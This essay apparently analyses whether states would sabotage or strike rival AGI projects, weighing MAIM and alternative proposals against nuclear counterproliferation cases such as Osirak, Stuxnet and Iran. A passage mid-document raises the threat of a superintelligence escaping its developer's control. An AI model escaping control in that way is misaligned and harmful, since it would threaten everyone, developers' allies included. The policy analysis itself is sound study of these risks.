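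**Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government has more reason to strike now if it expects its rival to attack later, or to make intolerable demands once the rival is stronger. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, countries they had already fought. But the United States let China's first nuclear test go ahead in 1964, only a decade after the two countries had fought in Korea.

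Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash think leaders might risk war if they believed both that a rival's AGI would leave them defenseless against enemies intent on destroying them, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Israel could plausibly believe both about Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A Chinese leader considering missile strikes on American soil would find it much harder to believe that force could succeed without such a war.

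Burdette and Demelash's most surprising finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM, the sabotage standoff that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, depends mainly on the opposite, with countries that are behind attacking the leader. The nuclear record supports Burdette and Demelash here. The governments that bombed nuclear programs in peacetime, Israel and the United States, already had nuclear weapons and were trying to keep another country from getting them. Egypt, which had none, drew up plans in 1967 to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona but never carried them out. (Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980 without having nuclear weapons, but the two countries were already at war.) The large exception is that the United States did not attack the Soviet program to preserve its monopoly of 1945–49, and this is also the case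 closest in scale to a contest between the United States and China.

Clark concludes from the framework that explaining AI to leaders could itself be dangerous, because those who become convinced that it is immensely powerful are more likely to attack. In the Chinese case, Robert Johnson's analysis was calming, which suggests that the effect depends on what leaders are told.

### The argument that AI is different

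Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* in response to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks co-wrote. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons so much faster than anyone else that it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, and that its rivals could not rely on promises of restraint. They trace the danger to an "intelligence recursion", AI research that runs without human researchers, which could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

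Robert Johnson's main reason for not attacking China's nuclear program in 1964 was that the United States would remain superior even if China got the bomb. If proponents of AI deterrence are right about the stakes, that reason does not apply to a rival's AI project. The closest nuclear case is Israel's fear of Iraq, but a few Iraqi bombs would not have stopped Israel from using its own nuclear weapons.

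James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), doubts that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence, because a disarming strike would have to work the first time without a realistic test. The enemy could also use decoys, keep its command systems off the internet and deliver weapons by other routes. Delaney adds that even a clever attack, such as one using tiny drones to jam missile launchers, could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. I find this persuasive for an early superintelligence, but less so for a later one, whose inventions nobody can predict.

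Even if Fearon is right, an attack could still happen. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports his point, since the United States went to war over weapons programs that did not exist.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe another danger that has no parallel in the nuclear cases. A superintelligence that escaped its developer's control would threaten everybody, so even the developer's allies would have reason to worry about the project. The attacks on Osirak were not motivated by fear that Iraq would lose control of the reactor.

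Hendrycks and Khoja also expect sabotage to be easy, at least for now. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little persuading to spy on such targets and prepare attacks, because that is their job. The long covert campaign against Iran supports this last point, but its results are less favorable to their argument, because Iran's program kept growing.

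Michael Mazarr of RAND disagrees that the targets are easy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. David Abecassis, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is equally skeptical of covert methods. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier copy. Different owners run different kinds of hardware, and could switch machines off before a worm reached them all. Stuxnet broke only about a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz, even though Natanz was a far more uniform target, with thousands of identical centrifuges in one plant.

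Abecassis also reports on two series of tabletop exercises about AI, in which players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides' AI kept advancing, only more slowly. In the games he had seen, nothing stopped that progress, not even unrestricted hacking or missile strikes. He warns that the sample is small, but the outcome looks a lot like that of Iran's nuclear program between 2007 and 2021.

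### Would an attack start a war?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war with each other, and Delaney thinks China would hesitate to risk one by striking American soil. An attack on AI infrastructure might also do more damage than the attacker intended, because the economy and the armed forces depend on the same equipment. The 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union shows that nuclear powers can exchange fire without a nuclear war. But both governments backed away from a larger war, and the Soviet Union did not attack China's nuclear plants.

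Even hacking carries some risk. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, notes that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings in support of AI deterrence. They infer that vague threats can deter, because nobody has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. If they are right, this also counts against them, because such threats might also deter China from attacking the data centers and power plants it would have to sabotage.

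Stuxnet did not lead to war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons and preferred to play down the damage. An American company that lost a training run worth billions of dollars might not stay quiet. The covert conflict with Iran also eventually escalated into open war.

### When would an attacker act?

AI projects have few visible milestones comparable to a nuclear program's first reactor fuel or first test. Wildeford and Delaney expect governments to advance by "salami slicing", in small steps none of which seems to justify an attack. Iran did this with uranium enrichment, going from 20% to 60% in April 2021 without an air strike. The lack of an obvious trigger postponed an attack but did not prevent it. Israel and the United States attacked in 2025, although Iran, as far as anyone knows, had not decided to build a bomb.

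Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion, in which AI designs its own successors, as the red line. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A system that writes software on its own is acceptable, but it could start designing its successor a day later, and some people expect the recursion to finish before a rival notices. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years, and that inspections could later support an earlier line. Abecassis finds this circular, since a rival would admit inspectors only under threat, and the threat can't be enforced without inspectors. Netanyahu's 2012 red line supports Abecassis's objection, because inspectors were already counting Iran's uranium when he drew it.

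A long period of uncertainty may be more dangerous than the arrival of AGI, according to the editors' summary of Sarah Kreps's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Iran spent years close to a bomb and was attacked twice, while North Korea built one and is now much harder to attack. In the same collection, Miles Brundage answers that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety, a problem with no close counterpart in the nuclear cases.

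### Doubtful intelligence

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was the first detailed critique of MAIM, published about a week after the proposal. As Mazarr restates the critique, they doubted that any government would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. They feared that if each side watched the other for signs of a breakthrough, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

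The American misreading of China's program in 1964 illustrates the first problem. Poor intelligence makes an attack less wise, but it has not always stopped attackers. The British attacked Vemork knowing little about what the heavy water was for, and Israel bombed al-Kibar when American agencies had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a government might attack too early on bad information. They answer that the race for superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a fair point, but a false alarm would have much worse consequences under a policy of attacking at the first sign of a recursion than under a policy of waiting.

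### The incentive to race anyway

Rehman and his co-authors also question whether the threat would deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a threatened country may as well keep going and hope to finish.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning the race at 100 and gives itself a 20% chance of finishing despite sabotage. Racing is then worth 20 to it. If obeying the threat means giving up advanced AI altogether, obeying is worth nothing, so the government races even though it will probably fail. But if the threat covers only fully automated AI research, and the AI that the government may still build is worth 30, it should obey. The threat of a wider war would also favor obeying, but that is deterrence by punishment rather than by denial.

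Hendrycks and Khoja give essentially this second answer. They would reserve sabotage for especially risky methods, so that a rival could continue with safer ones. Iran's behavior after 2012 supports their view, since Iran kept its centrifuges running while staying under Israel's limit on 20% uranium. They also argue that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and that the rival's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

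Saddam's turn to a secret program after losing Osirak supports the critics. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar American strategy of protecting data centers, concealing progress, and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It is uncertain how well an AI project could hide, because the biggest data centers are easy to see today but the software running in them is not.

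A country that is behind can also steal the leader's model, which is much less dangerous than attacking. A. Q. Khan's theft of a centrifuge design is a modest nuclear precedent. The design eventually ran at Natanz, but Iran needed years to make it work. A stolen model would work as soon as the thief had enough chips to run it. Delaney reasons that if China expects to be able to steal a model, it has less need for sabotage.

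### Putting a number on it

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will come to expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work roughly as its inventors predict.

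The first two figures alone imply a 42% chance of Chinese attacks that delay the United States by six months or more. Delaney includes hacking and anonymous sabotage, which might never lead to war, so his estimate could be consistent with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war. It still seems high to me, because Stuxnet probably set Iran's enrichment back by less than three months, and a six-month delay might require the kind of open attack that nuclear powers have so far avoided. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. The nuclear cases suggest that the likelihood of missile attacks is close to the low end, and that hacking is much more likely.

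### An American proposal to prepare for strikes

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what the United States should do if China were about to build AGI. It recommends an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Its summary and recommendations do not mention strikes on data centers.

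Stokes seems to have gone further at an online event. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted by the blogger ludditus in *Look who wants to start another war!*, Stokes said that Washington should prepare for scenarios that call for extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centers. He wanted agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

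The blogger's title is one reaction. An AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), attributes the proposal to the report itself and describes it as widely criticized as reckless, but names no critics. (The OECD warns that entries in the monitor do not represent its official views.)

The Pentagon asked for a plan to bomb China's nuclear plants in 1963, and Perry ordered one for Yongbyon in 1994. Neither led to an attack, so asking for a plan doesn't show that a government wants to use it. The mistakes of 1964 suggest that Stokes's question about intelligence is also the right one to ask early. The danger is that Chinese officials can't tell whether a plan is an exercise or a sign that the US intends to attack. Discussing strikes publicly gives them a reason to scatter and protect their data centers, as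 Iran protected its nuclear facilities by building them inside mountains.

The rest of the CNAS analysis weakens the case for strikes. It finds that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. It also finds that AGI has so far mattered less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. It adds that AGI may arrive without any distinct or observable moment, in which case a president would not know when to order a strike. On Burdette and Demelash's framework, these findings point to a smaller and slower shift in power, and so less reason to attack.

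### Resilience and restraint

Mazarr bases his alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, on a similar expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the others. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, and make its data centers and wider society harder to disrupt.

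He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain vulnerable to one. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also draws on Cold War stability. Its strategy is meant to make sure that the United States can survive whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

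The counterproliferation cases give mixed support for resilience. Amazon's customers recovered quickly in March 2026 if they could move their work elsewhere. The mountain above Fordow protected it from Israel until American bombers joined in, and may have delayed an attack by years. But Fordow also drew attention, and the United States publicized a bomb built for such targets. Hendrycks and Khoja would likewise treat a heavily protected AI project as evidence of hostile intent. Resilience is more reassuring if both sides build it at about the same time, but no nuclear case shows two rivals doing that before either had a bomb.

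The promises in Mazarr's plan face the same assurance problem as threats. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes outside RAND, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. Breaking a promise that would seriously harm the country today may do it little harm once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The government's intentions may also change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones.

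Iran faced the second obstacle when President Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement, and Libya faced it when Britain joined the war against Qaddafi. Neither case involved the enormous gain in power that Patell and Guest have in mind. Such a gain would make a promise even harder to believe.

They suggest measures that would be harder to reverse than a promise, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behavior. Complete trust may not be necessary. Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003 despite having plenty of reasons for doubt. A Chinese leader who doubts that superintelligence can defeat nuclear weapons, or that the United States will get it first, also needs less persuading not to risk a war.
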